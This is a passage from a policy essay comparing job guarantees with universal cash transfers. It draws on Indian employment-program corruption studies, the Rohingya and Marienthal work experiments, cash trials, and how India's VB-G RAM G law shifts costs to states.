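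On May 1, 2007, halfway through the study period, the state raised the minimum daily wage from 55 rupees to 70. Many officials began claiming the higher wage in their records, but workers received none of the increase. Workers' ignorance of the increase does not explain this, because households that knew about it did 72% of the work and earned no more than the others.

Complaining seemed pointless to most workers. About 36% reported problems at work, but only 7% said they had taken or would take a problem to the higher officials responsible for hearing it. The increase did partly reach workers in villages where a nongovernmental organization was active, though those villages may have differed in other ways.

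Niehaus and Sukhtankar then asked why officials who did not fear complaints paid workers anything. They found that officials paid more in villages with plenty of land and few laborers, where people could earn more from farmers. The private wage therefore helped to set the public one, the reverse of what a job guarantee is meant to do. A corrupt official pays just enough to attract workers and keeps the rest, so landowners do not have to compete with a better offer.

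The Orissa workers' main protection against theft was therefore the chance to work for someone else. If machines took over most farm work, the workers would lose that protection, and a dishonest official could pay them even less.

In *Corruption Dynamics*, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012) argue that officials who expect to keep stealing for years steal less now because they have more to lose by getting caught. They estimate that this effect prevented about 64% of the extra theft that the wage increase would otherwise have caused. By the same logic, officials should steal more when they expect a program to end soon, and governments have usually designed public works to be temporary.

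### Fingerprints and invoices

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh tried to prevent theft when wages were paid. Many workers could not read, and they often gave their savings passbooks to the village official who supervised the work. He withdrew everyone's wages and handed out the cash. Under a new system, a local woman working for a bank paid each worker after a machine matched the worker's fingerprint to a smartcard. This reform also raised private wages.

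Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, used the same random rollout to study theft in an area with 19 million people. After two years, only about half of payments in the areas that got the cards first used them. Even so, households there earned 24% more from the program than households in the areas still waiting, while government spending had not changed. Leakage was an estimated 18%, compared with 30.7% in the waiting areas. Those two percentages are imprecise because many households had more than one job card, but the rise in earnings does not depend on them.

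Officials had been claiming wages for people who did no work and didn't know about the claims. The payment system then began requiring a real person's fingerprint to collect the money, which gave officials more reason to provide the work they reported. The change raised the share of households that worked for the program by 7 percentage points, from 42%.

The state used the same cards to pay small monthly pensions to old, widowed or disabled people, which gives the closest available comparison between jobs and cash. In areas without the cards, about 6% of pension money went missing, a fifth of the job program's rate. The cards cut that loss by nearly half. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that a pension office pays a mostly fixed list of people the same amount every month, while the job program has to work out each week whom to pay and how much.

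The pension figure may be too low, because the researchers asked only about bribes people paid to collect their money during the three months of the study. A widow who had bribed someone years earlier to get on the pension list would not have been counted. A universal payment would offer fewer chances for that kind of bribe, since nobody would have to prove they were poor enough to qualify.

Bihar, a poor northern state, changed how money reached village governments. They had been getting it in advance, after two higher levels of officials approved each request, and often sent in the workers' names months later. From September 2012, randomly chosen areas received wage money only after entering the names of the people who had worked. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2017), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, found that spending fell by 24% in those areas, while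 a household survey showed no fall in work or wages. The median wealth that local officials declared was 14% lower. (One of the researchers, Santhosh Mathew, had helped design the reform as head of the state department in charge.)

In Andhra Pradesh, workers received the money that officials had been stealing, but in Bihar the government kept it. Bihar's workers also waited longer for their pay. With few villagers to defend the reform, local officials persuaded the state to drop it after seven months. The central government later adopted a similar system nationally, and spending on wages fell by 19% and stayed down.

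India also relies on villagers to catch theft. At a social audit, auditors present the official records at a public meeting, and villagers say whether they did the work and got the money. The new law requires a social audit at least every six months. These meetings could spare workers from having to complain alone, as those in Orissa did, but the officials they expose need to face some consequence. In Bihar, according to Banerjee and colleagues, every 100 ordinary government audits led to 94 formal demands for an explanation, but only about three complaints to the police and one or two dismissals.

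### Face checks at the worksite

The Indian government gave corruption as one reason for replacing MGNREGA. The Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat* (2025) says inspectors found projects that did not exist, machines doing work meant for people, and staff bypassing the digital attendance system. Even a small amount of theft can damage a program politically. Gaduh, Hanna and Olken surveyed about 47,000 welfare administrators and recipients in Indonesia for *The Marginal Disutility from Corruption in Social Programs*. Mentioning corruption lowered people's opinion of a program as much as cutting its aid by over 20% would have, and the amount of corruption made little difference. A cash program that leaks 6% may therefore be as vulnerable to a scandal as a job program that leaks 30%.

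Since 2022, worksite supervisors in India have had to photograph workers twice a day with an app that records the location. In July 2025 the rural development ministry complained that supervisors were uploading unrelated pictures or photographing old photographs, according to Chronicle India's *Issues in MGNREGS Digital Attendance System*. The government responded by introducing face matching. Each worker first completes an identity check, called e-KYC, that stores a photograph linked to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. According to LibTech India (2025), a group of engineers and social scientists that monitors public programs, the app then records attendance only if each day's photograph matches the stored one.

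Verifying workers with a phone camera makes it harder to claim wages for people who are not there, but a genuine worker can lose a day's pay if the phone has no signal or the camera fails to recognize her. A worker who had migrated to a city for a few months could miss the original check.

Official removals of workers from the rolls rose from 14.9 million in 2021–22 to 55.3 million the next year, as the government pushed states to link job cards to Aadhaar. Many of the records listed people as "not willing to work" even though the village had not held the legally required hearing. LibTech India's *Sharp Fall in Worker Rolls During the Transition from MGNREGA* (2026) found that the number of registered workers fell again when the new law took effect, dropping by 6.8 million to 263 million between June 29 and July 14. About 2.6 million of those removed had worked within roughly the past three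 years.

Some of these people had presumably died or moved away, and some entries may have been fake or duplicated. LibTech India cautions that the totals do not show why any particular worker left the rolls. But its field staff had seen officials in some places refuse work to people who had not finished the earlier checks.

The ministry says e-KYC is not a condition for getting work, according to Civilsdaily's *All workers shifted to VB-G RAM G; e-KYC is not mandatory*. The rules also allow exceptions when the network or a device fails. The Wire (2026) reported that nearly 95% of active workers had completed e-KYC two months after the law took effect, which left 5.7 million who had not. Their access to work depends on whether the local supervisor knows about the exceptions and is willing to use them. This gives supervisors back some of the discretion that the app was supposed to remove.

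Jairam Ramesh, a leader of the opposition Congress party, charged that the technology is there "not to facilitate but to exclude", according to The New Indian Express' *Congress dubs VB-GRAM-G Act 'Rozgar Adhikar chori', slams Centre* (2026). The worker counts do not prove that the government intended this, though a woman who loses a week's wages to a bad photograph is worse off either way. Local officials who profit from theft also have a reason to exaggerate problems with the technology. In Andhra Pradesh, some of them tried to delay the smartcards by pointing to the trouble the cards caused recipients.

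The government is adding more automated checks. In October it launched a more secure version of the app (Odisha Diary, *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version*, 2026). AI systems will also look for possible fraud, and people will make the final decisions (Hindustan Times, *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G*, 2026). A laborer who lives on each week's pay may struggle if her wages stop while an official reviews the case.

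### Jobs as political favors

Some officials use their control over jobs to gain votes instead of money. This is a form of clientelism, in which politicians exchange individual benefits for political support, usually through local brokers. The WPA was vulnerable to this because it had more applicants than places. During Kentucky's 1938 Democratic Senate primary, WPA officials pressed workers to support Alben Barkley, the incumbent and an ally of Roosevelt. His opponent, the state's governor, used state employees in much the same way.

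Congress responded with the Hatch Act, which Roosevelt signed in August 1939, a few weeks after the WPA strike. The act made it a crime to promise or withhold relief jobs in return for political support. It also barred most federal employees from taking an active part in campaigns. This protected them from bosses who would pressure them to campaign, but it also stopped them from campaigning by choice. Such protections can also backfire, as when prosecutors used one against the Minneapolis strikers.

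Argentina's Jefes plan, launched in 2002 during an economic collapse, became open to patronage when the government stopped accepting applicants within months. Anyone who still needed a place then had to find somebody who controlled one, often a mayor or a neighborhood broker. The picket organizations that had blocked roads to demand jobs also won places to distribute, in the Jefes plan and in later work programs, and some expected members to attend marches in return.

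The picket organizations complicate the idea that public jobs strengthen workers by bringing them together. They had leverage over the government and used it to get jobs for poor people. But a leader who can get a woman a job and also take it away has power over her too. She may march because she believes in the cause or because she is afraid of losing her job, and the government cannot tell which by looking at the crowd.

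A true job guarantee would weaken both the broker and the picket leader, because a promise of a job is worth little to someone who can get one anyway. India's program fell far short of this. In the Andhra Pradesh areas without smartcards, fewer than 4% of workers said they could get public work whenever they wanted it. Yet Das and Maiorano found that the state's ruling party did not use the program to buy votes, which suggests that scarce jobs do not always lead to patronage.

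### How cash programs fail

A universal payment gives local brokers almost nothing to trade for political support, but national politicians can still choose when to increase it. Brazil's government sharply raised its main cash benefit for poor families two months before the 2022 presidential election, with the increase due to expire at the end of the year. President Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost. Voters can accept an increase and still vote against the president who granted it, provided that the ballot is secret and their next payment does not depend on how they vote.

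Identity checks pose a more serious problem, because they can make a program look less corrupt while leaving more people without money. Suppose the cash program in the earlier illustration pays 1 to each of 100 names, three of them invented. A strict fingerprint check removes the three fakes but also turns away ten real people. The government now pays out 87, the agents still take 2, and leakage falls from 5% to about 2%. Leakage counts only stolen money, so it leaves out the ten people who now get nothing.

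In the Indian state of Jharkhand, each eligible household has a right to a fixed amount of subsidized grain every month without working for it, so the program has more in common with cash than with a public job. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) examines a fingerprint requirement that the state introduced in random order across 132 sub-districts. The requirement did not reduce leakage on average. It raised the share of recipients who got nothing in a given month by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, or nearly 300,000 people, though the statistical evidence for that increase is fairly weak. The losses fell mostly on households that had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar, which tended to be poorer and less educated.

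The state then used its new digital records to reduce deliveries to ration shops. It assumed that dealers still had any grain they had not recorded handing out, including grain from earlier months that some may have sold. Dealers passed part of the shortage on to recipients. Where the records went back furthest, the value of deliveries fell by 37%, and recipients bore about a third of the cut. Some recipients confirmed by fingerprint that they had received more grain than they took home. Protests from dealers and recipients forced the state to suspend the cuts after four months. Across the two reforms, 1.5 to 2 million people lost their benefits at some point.

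Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of the harm on how the state handled the change. They estimate that the state could have reduced leakage without hurting recipients if it had written off the missing grain and started afresh. Andhra Pradesh had introduced its smartcards over several years and let staff pay people whose fingerprints did not work. Drèze et al. call Muralidharan and colleagues' summary of the results misleading. They argue that the brief period of reduced deliveries does not change the basic finding that fingerprinting caused "pain without gain".

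Jharkhand had also been canceling ration cards that it considered fake. The Wire reported on a survey by the same researchers, which found that about 88% of the canceled cards belonged to genuine households. Sending cash straight to bank accounts would bypass dealers who hand over less grain than they record, but it would not help people the government had wrongly removed from the list.

### Local bosses and central control

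A foreman on a job guarantee project can punish individuals, for example by leaving a woman off the week's work list because her brother spoke at a meeting, and nobody outside the village will hear about it. Guaranteed work is therefore least reliable for the people most likely to challenge their employers or the local government. A universal cash transfer removes the foreman's power but gives greater power to whoever runs the central payment system, who could stop payments to one person, one district or the whole country within days.

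A job guarantee can also depend on central control. MGNREGA let the central government withhold money from a state over irregularities, and in March 2022 it froze funds to West Bengal, which an opposition party governed. The state had about 25.5 million registered workers in June 2026, but only 10,816 were active, meaning they had worked for the program in the current or previous three financial years. Neighboring Bihar had 27.4 million registered workers and 9 million active ones. LibTech India, which compiled the figures, does not give a reason for the difference, but the freeze is the obvious explanation. The new law also lets the central government suspend funds over serious irregularities, so workers can still lose their jobs through a measure meant to stop local officials from stealing from them.

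A guaranteed job therefore exposes people to both local and central control, while universal cash exposes them mainly to central control. Local control is probably the greater threat in everyday bargaining with an employer, because a worker cannot rely on a guaranteed job that a local political boss can take away. Theft from her wages also makes the job a weaker fallback. The evidence on this point favors cash, but most of it comes from Indian programs in villages with weak administration.

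Central control is more dangerous to people's power over the government. The danger is probably greatest when the government cuts off only some people, who would lack the numbers that American pensioners had in 1981. If a government stops payments only to strikers, or to one unpopular region, most voters still get their money and have less reason to object. The government could also blame the identity system, so that each person who lost her income would spend weeks trying to fix what looked like a technical fault. She could look for a job in the meantime if automation were only partial, but under full automation she would have no wage to fall back on.

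## Social status and the non-monetary value of work

A reliable public wage or cash transfer can still leave the recipient feeling useless. That is bad in itself, and it also weakens her bargaining position. If a warehouse packer would be ashamed to take a public job or to let people know she lived on a transfer, her manager can guess that she will put up with a lot before she quits.

Supporters of job guarantees often say that work gives people dignity, a word that covers at least three goods. Well-being is how a person feels from day to day and how satisfied she is with her life. Self-respect is her belief that she and the things she does are worth something. Standing is what other people think of her. A night cleaner may take pride in her work, feel exhausted by it and go unnoticed by the people whose offices she cleans. The two parts of well-being can also differ. *Work, Wellbeing, and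 Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which unemployed people felt about as good during the day as people with jobs, because they had more leisure, but were much less satisfied with their lives.

Social status is the hardest of these to measure. In the experiments on work and cash, researchers asked participants where they thought they ranked, but did not ask the participants' neighbors where they would place them.

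### What the factory had supplied

Much of this research goes back to Marienthal, the Austrian town that later tried a job guarantee. The town depended on a single factory, which closed in the Great Depression and left most residents without work. A 1933 study by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that residents did less with their free time even though they had much more of it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, although the library had stopped charging for loans. Men dawdled in the street and could hardly say how they had spent the day. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one woman who said she missed more than her pay, because a person shut up alone at home "isn't really alive".

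Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory. In it, pay is the manifest benefit of a job, the one people take it for. Five latent benefits come with the job whether or not anyone intends them: a structure for the day and week, contact with others, a share in a purpose larger than one's own, status and identity, and regular activity. If she was right, a cash transfer replaces only the pay when someone loses a job, while a decent public job could replace all six benefits.

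The psychologist David Fryer disagreed, arguing that unemployment does most of its harm through poverty, because people who are short of money cannot plan or act on their plans. The first Marienthal study could not separate the two explanations, since the town had lost its wages and its work together. According to Chan and colleagues, an Australian study that compared the two theories found some support for both. Financial strain was the best predictor of how unemployed people felt, but status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, while social contact and regular activity did not. The study surveyed people at only one point in time, so some of those who reported more strain may have been unhappier to begin with.

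### Work, or the same money without it

To separate the effects of work from the effects of its wage, researchers have to give some people a job and others the same money without one. Hussam and colleagues did this with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled mass killings in Myanmar. They randomly assigned 149 camp blocks to three groups for eight weeks. People in the cash group received 450 taka a week, about $5.30, for answering a five-minute survey. People in the work group earned the same amount on average, at 150 taka a day for about three days a week. A control group received 50 taka a week for the survey alone. A weekly payment of 450 taka was a lot of money in the camps, where average savings were 195 taka.

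The job was to walk around the block four times a day and mark on a picture sheet what 15 neighbors were doing, such as napping, praying or sitting at a tea stall. It took about two and a half hours a day. Almost everyone completed it, and mistakes fell to around 5% after the first weeks.

The job produced a gain of 0.21 over the control group on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, and people's sense of control and stability. Cash produced a gain of 0.06, small enough to be due to chance. Depression affected 78% of the sample in the camps, and the job lowered the rate by ten percentage points. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are hard to fake to please an interviewer. Cash raised life satisfaction but little else. Six weeks after the job ended, former workers still reported less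 stress and better health than the control group.

After the eight weeks, the researchers unexpectedly offered another week of work and asked for the lowest wage each person would accept. Roughly two-thirds were willing to work it for nothing. More than half of all the workers chose the unpaid week even when they could have been paid 200 taka, about $2.50, for answering a short survey instead.

Hussam and colleagues looked for the reason and found the clearest evidence in how refugees saw their place in the family. They asked refugees to rank themselves against the person who brought most value to the family and the equivalent person in the community. Men ranked themselves higher in the family when they had the job and lower when they got the cash, while women ranked themselves higher with either. The effect on community rank was smaller and largely disappeared once the researchers controlled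 for family rank. The experiment therefore shows a gain in well-being and self-respect, at least for men, but provides much less evidence about social standing.

The camps were also an unusual place to offer someone a job. Refugees could not legally work in Bangladesh, only 11% of the sample had worked in the previous month, and people spent hours a day idle. The job was easy to like, with short hours, light duties and no risk of dismissal. Hussam and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn against applying its results to other places and kinds of work. Where ordinary jobs exist, people who want structure and company can often find them without government help, and people with cash can use it to train or start a business. The camps may be a better guide to full automation, when people who wanted paid work could not find any. Even then, people who had lived comfortably without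 jobs for years would differ from refugees who had just lost their homes and relatives.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

The modern guarantee ran from October 2020 to March 2024 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The public employment service promised a job to every resident who had been out of work for nine months or more. After about eight weeks of training, some people took private-sector jobs, often with a wage subsidy, but the largest group joined a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, kept up public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. The jobs paid the minimum set by collective bargaining, around €1,500 a month. Nobody refused a job, although they could have done so without losing unemployment benefits.

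In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the program with three comparisons. They sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to start four months earlier than the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the early starters had jobs. They also compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three nearby towns, which let them follow the effects after the second group had started. Finally, they compared the whole municipality with a weighted average of similar ones. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared, with no sign that other people had lost work as a result.

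The surveys measured Jahoda's benefits on a scale from 0 to 1. Early starters averaged 0.68, against 0.57 for people still waiting. They felt more active and much better recognized by others, and their general well-being was 0.73 against 0.58. They also scored higher on time structure, shared purpose and social contact, but those differences could be due to chance. The job had no clear effect on anxiety or depression. Only about 20 people in each group answered these questions, so the surveys could have missed a moderate effect.

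Early starters and people still waiting to start rated their social status almost the same, at about 0.6, well above the 0.5 that unemployed people in the other towns reported. A year later the gap with those towns was slightly wider. Kasy and Lehner suggest that people began to feel better about their position once they knew a job was coming. If so, some of the status came from being promised a job rather than from working. But only about a third of the people in the other towns answered the survey, compared with roughly three-quarters in Gramatneusiedl, and those who answered may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

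Early starters also had about €390 a month more than those still waiting, and no group received that money without a job, so the program cannot show how much of the improvement came from working. The refugee experiment separated the effect of work from the effect of money, but in a very unusual labor market. Given both studies, long-term unemployed people probably gain something from a decent job that the same money would not give them, but the size of that gain is uncertain. In Gramatneusiedl, the gains in Jahoda's benefits were still present after a year, while the jobs continued.

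### Three years of cash

Cash can improve mental health too. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by Kasy and Lehner, reports that recipients in the German trial that paid €1,200 a month had better mental health, were more satisfied with their lives and felt more sense of purpose. They slept more, spent more time with friends, saved more and gave more money to others. A substantial share of the gains lasted after the payments stopped. The researchers, including Kasy, link the gains to recipients feeling more in control of their lives.

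The gain in purpose among the German recipients counts against the view that only a job can supply it, but most of them had steady jobs and kept them. They already had a workplace, colleagues and a reason to get up, and the money added the freedom to change things. The trial doesn't show what the same payment would do for someone without a workplace, colleagues or a reason to get up. In a comment published by the University of Oxford (2025), the researchers say that the German program met the needs of young employed people, while the other program met those of marginalized unemployed people.

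Sarah Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients' stress and mental health improved in the first year of the OpenResearch trial. By the second year, recipients were doing no better on these measures than the control group, even though the payments continued. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity suggests that payments have to be generous and predictable enough for people to make real changes. Size may explain part of the contrast with the German trial, where payments raised household income by more. Predictability explains less of it, since both trials promised three years of payments. Many of the American participants also had no job when the trial began, so they may have lacked the non-monetary benefits of work that the Germans already had, but no one has tested that explanation.

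### What unemployed people would choose

*What Do Unemployed Workers Want* (Lehner, 2026) surveyed 1,215 unemployed people in Austria by telephone in 2021 about a guaranteed job and a guaranteed income. The job would be local nonprofit work for anyone unemployed for more than a year. The income would go to everyone with no conditions. Each person heard one of three monthly amounts, chosen at random and used for both policies.

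| Monthly amount | Supported guaranteed jobs | Supported guaranteed income | Would take the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000, about the average unemployment benefit | 73% | 53% | 34% |
| €1,500, a low wage | 88% | 63% | 69% |
| €2,000, a living wage | 91% | 71% | 84% |

Overall, 84% supported guaranteed jobs and 62% supported guaranteed income. Most people supported both, and hardly anyone wanted the income but not the jobs. The Levy Institute, where Tcherneva works, published the study. The comparison is biased toward the job guarantee because the survey described the income as replacing all existing social benefits and the job as an addition to them. An unemployed person offered €1,000 in place of benefits worth about €1,000 would gain little until she found work.

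The last column is more informative about the value of work apart from the pay. The €1,000 job paid about as much as the average respondent already received without working, and only a third would take it. Two-thirds of the refugees were willing to work for nothing. The Austrians' answers were hypothetical, and a full working week is more demanding than a few short rounds of a camp. Still, for most unemployed people in a rich country, the non-monetary benefits of an ordinary public job do not seem to outweigh the trouble of doing it. They want the work if it also pays, which is consistent with the results in Gramatneusiedl, where nobody turned down a job at around €1,500.

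People whose last job had more prestige were less willing to accept a guaranteed job. A laid-off accountant may see a parks department job as a step down, even at a wage she could live on. For workers like her, the guarantee is a weaker fallback than its pay suggests. This matters under automation because AI could displace professionals too.

### Elster's objection

In his 1988 essay *Is There (or Should There Be) a Right to Work?*, the social theorist Jon Elster argued that a right to work might defeat its own purpose.

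1. The main reason to promise people jobs, and not just money, is that work gives them self-respect.
2. Work gives self-respect only if other people want what the worker produces.
3. Under a right to work, the government has to create jobs because people have a claim to them, whether or not anyone wants the output.
4. Jobs created for that reason therefore cannot supply the self-respect that was supposed to justify them.

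Elster had written earlier about states of mind that people cannot reach by aiming at them. For example, someone who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake. On his account, self-respect is similar. People gain it by doing something useful, so a program cannot provide it if self-respect is all the program produces.

The argument against a job guarantee is easiest to answer for care work. Suppose the program pays a woman to visit a widower who cannot cook. He wants his lunch and would notice if she didn't come. The government may have created her post because she needed a job, but neither of them has reason to care about that. The third step of the argument confuses why a job exists with whether anyone wants what it produces. A shipyard kept open by government contracts awarded to save jobs still builds ships. The widower also cannot pay for the visit, so the second step must mean that people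 want the output, not that they would buy it at cost.

Elster had in mind a road that nobody uses. The crew that builds it still gets wages, company and a reason to get up in the morning, so their well-being may improve. But they cannot honestly tell themselves that the road helped anyone. If no one has told them that the village it leads to is empty, they may believe for a while that it did.

The third case is a task that a machine does better while a worker watches. People want the output, unlike the crew's empty road, but nobody needs her to produce it. Some watchers are useful because they catch mistakes, but if the machine makes fewer mistakes when she leaves it alone, her job is only to be present. Elster's second step needs a small addition to cover her case. Others must want the product, and her work must also make some difference to whether they get it. Under full automation, many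 guaranteed jobs could fail this test even if everything they appeared to produce was valuable. Care jobs might continue to pass it the longest, because the widower may want a person to talk to over lunch, however well the machine cooks.

The refugee experiment unintentionally tested this argument. The researchers invented the job to study what having a job does to people, which is very close to creating it for the sake of self-respect, and it still helped the workers. But the workers had reason to think their output was useful, because the researchers had told them that aid organizations needed better information about life in the camps. That belief may be enough for eight weeks. A national program would have to sustain it for years, while newspapers looked for useless projects such as roads nobody drives on.

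The family rankings raise a more basic doubt about the second step. Men felt more valuable to their families when they earned money than when they received the same amount without working. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that the job's usefulness to the community made a difference. This is only suggestive, because they did not vary the job's usefulness between workers, but people may respect themselves more for earning a living than for what they make. Governments in the Gulf states long employed most working citizens, often with light workloads and good pay. According to Chan and colleagues, public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones. Public jobs there also offer more money and security, so the employees' happiness is weak evidence about whether they feel useful.

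A government that subsidizes jobs favors people who like working over those who would rather have the money and spend their time in other ways. Two years after Elster, the philosopher Richard Arneson asked in *Is Work Special?* whether this is fair. He treats the question as one of distributive justice, so special support for work must be justified by how it helps people who are badly off, not by an assumption that a working life is better. One possible justification is that a woman whom every employer turns away can spend her basic income on almost anything except being hired. This justification is strongest for the people the Marienthal program served, and it does not support making people work against their will.

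*Against the Right to Work, For the Right to Contribute* (2025) argues that a proposed right must pass tests of efficacy and efficiency, and that the non-monetary benefits of work cannot justify a right to work in preference to a basic income. The alternative named in its title is a right to contribute. People can contribute without an employer, for example by volunteering. Chan and colleagues report that, among older adults, volunteering for as little as an hour a week is associated with greater life satisfaction and sense of purpose.

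An article in Basic Income News makes a practical version of this reply. It argues that a basic income lets people who are happy in their jobs keep them, while a job guarantee does nothing for those who do better outside a job. The writer's mother spent years in a dead-end service job and found her vocation, making a vegan meat substitute, only after her employer fired her. But the writer concedes that unemployed people who simply want a job may gain more from the guarantee. Under full automation that group could be very large, and the argument that people can keep their jobs would no longer apply.

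### Shame

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity argues that both policies avoid stigma by design. When everybody gets a benefit, receiving it reveals nothing about the recipient. This argument is persuasive for a universal payment but less so for a guaranteed job, because although everyone may ask for one, mostly people without a good private job will. In the 1930s Americans joked that WPA stood for "We Poke Along". A public worker may have an income and a workplace, but she has little standing if her neighbors assume that no one else would hire her. Higher pay and visibly useful work would help by also attracting people with other options.

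A universal payment removes the shame of claiming benefits but not the shame of not working, and research on retirement suggests that the shame of not working is greater. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age and became pensioners, their life satisfaction rose, although their incomes and daily routines hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age. Chan and colleagues, who describe both results, take them as a sign of how much it harms able-bodied people to be without a job in a society that expects them to have one. Men usually suffer more than women from losing work, presumably because the expectation to work is stronger for men.

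The expectation that people work can weaken. A British study found that unemployment hurt less when a person's partner, or many people of the same sex in the region, were also out of work. If automation takes some people's jobs but not their neighbors', those who live on cash transfers will probably feel that expectation as strongly as unemployed people do now. If it takes nearly everyone's job, the expectation may fade, though perhaps not quickly. In the Rohingya camps, almost no one had a job, and having one still made a large difference.

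Having a choice about whether to work also matters for well-being. People who retire because they want to are usually content, while the 20% to 30% of retirees who feel forced out do much worse. Mothers at home who wanted a job were worse off than mothers who had a job and wished they were at home. On this evidence, a policy that lets people decide whether to work should do better than one that doesn't, which favors offering both a public job and an income that lets people turn it down.

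Chan and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, conclude that a basic income would be valuable but "highly insufficient" for well-being. They excluded basic income trials because most participants still work or need to. That is a fair reason in a review of life without work, but it means the conclusion rests on evidence about people in other situations. The evidence that losing work harms people comes mainly from the unemployed, who were looking for a job and often short of money, and a generous universal payment would at least relieve their lack of money. Lottery winners had plenty of money, and at least 85% of them kept working, which suggests that they valued more in their jobs than the pay. The review's warning that a basic income could make people dependent draws on spouses who lived on a partner's earnings and on citizens of the Gulf states, where governments later cut subsidies and often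 met protests with repression. That warning also applies to guaranteed jobs, since the Gulf governments had supported their citizens largely through public employment.

### Women's standing

India's employment guarantee was unusually well placed to affect how families and villages treat women. The 2005 law reserved at least a third of the work for women and required equal pay, and in recent years women have done more than half of the work. But for a long time the wages often went into an account in the husband's name, so a woman might not control the money she earned.

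In *On Her Own Account* (2021), Erica Field and colleagues tested a remedy in the state of Madhya Pradesh. Women in some villages got their own bank accounts, while women in others also got training in using them and had their wages from the public work program paid directly into the accounts. The second group later worked more than the women who got only an account, both in the program and for private employers. Three years later, the women in the second group were also more accepting of women who work, and they thought their communities were too. All the women could already ask for public work, so the change came from control over the wage.

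The refugee experiment supports the same conclusion. Women who received money, with or without the job, became more confident that they should have a say in household decisions and less tolerant of violence from husbands. The job, but not cash alone, also made women more likely to think that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The sample included only women whose husbands had let them take part, so it left out those with the least freedom.

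A woman's position at home seems to depend most on whether the money is hers. A universal payment to each adult would automatically give her money of her own, while a job guarantee would do so only if the wages went to the person who earned them. A job can also change people's views of what women may do, but a woman has to be able to get to the worksite, and some husbands will not allow it.

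## Whether the programs survive budgets and changes of government

A woman who relies on a public wage or a monthly payment to leave a bad job or a bad husband needs that income to continue. A government can end it by repealing the law, as India's parliament did with MGNREGA. It can also keep the law but underfund the program, or keep the payment the same while prices rise. A repeal requires a vote, which its opponents can organize against. When a program is underfunded, workers may blame the village clerk who has no job for them, and inflation can reduce a payment's value for years without a vote.

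### How India rationed a legal right

On paper, MGNREGA had no spending limit. The central government had to pay all wages for unskilled work and up to three-quarters of the cost of materials. If someone who asked for work got none within 15 days, the state government had to pay an unemployment allowance from its own budget. *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (Rout, 2025) lists these rules alongside those of the new law.

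The open-ended design helped during the pandemic. The central government had budgeted about 615 billion rupees for 2020–21, but it spent about 1.1 trillion after millions of migrants lost their jobs in the cities and returned to their villages. Households that got work that year averaged 52 days.

No later year has beaten that average. Since 2008–09, households that got work have averaged between 38 and 52 days a year, against the 100 promised, according to figures the rural development minister gave parliament, reported in The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026). The averages leave out households that asked for work and got none.

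A family may want only 40 days of work between harvests, so a low average number of days worked does not prove rationing. Using a national survey from 2009–10, Puja Dutta and colleagues at the World Bank found that 44% of the households that wanted work under the program got none. Some of the poorest states, where residents needed the work most, turned away the most people.

Officials could withhold work without openly breaking the law. The state owed applicants an allowance if it didn't provide work within 15 days, but the 15 days began only when a clerk recorded the application. If the clerk sent a woman away without a dated receipt, the state avoided owing her the allowance. The central government controlled the program's pace through its annual budget. When money ran low, wages arrived late, villages stopped opening worksites, and part of the next year's budget went to paying off the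 debts. In June 2025 the finance ministry told the program to spend no more than 60% of its annual budget in the first half of the year, which is hard to reconcile with a right to work on request.

In 2025–26, MGNREGA's last full year, the average days of work per participating household fell from 50 to 43. The total amount of work fell by 21.5%, and the number of households completing 100 days fell from 3.7 million to 2.2 million, according to a study by LibTech India and the NREGA Sangharsh Morcha reported in The Wire. Since the total fell faster than the average, about 9% fewer households must have received any work. By June 2026, campaigners were accusing officials of holding back work and leaving wages unpaid ahead of the changeover, according to Nitnaware's *Rural workers' groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout*.

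The government argues that rural India now needs the program less. Its official guide, from the Press Information Bureau, says poverty fell from 27.1% in 2011–12 to 5.3% in 2022–23 and concludes that an open-ended program no longer fits. Fewer days of public work may be good news if laborers have better options. But spending under the old law would have fallen automatically as fewer people asked for work, so falling need is a weak reason to fix the budget in advance.

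### Who pays for one more day of work

The government introduced its replacement bill on December 16, 2025, and the president signed it five days later. The law, VB-G RAM G, raises the guarantee from 100 days of work to 125, but it also changes who pays. The central government now sets each state's allocation in advance each year. Most states pay 40% of the cost of wages, materials and administration, while northeastern and Himalayan states pay 10%. If people ask for more work than the allocation covers, the state pays the entire excess. States also still pay the unemployment allowance.

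Suppose a day of work costs 500 rupees, of which 300 is the wage and 200 is materials. Under MGNREGA, someone denied work was owed a daily allowance of at least a quarter of the wage, or 75 rupees, for the first 30 days. The new law leaves the rate to later rules, and the table assumes it won't change.

| | State's cost of providing one more day | State's cost of refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| MGNREGA | 50 rupees | 75 rupees |
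| VB-G RAM G, within the allocation | 200 rupees | 75 rupees |
| VB-G RAM G, beyond the allocation | 500 rupees | 75 rupees |

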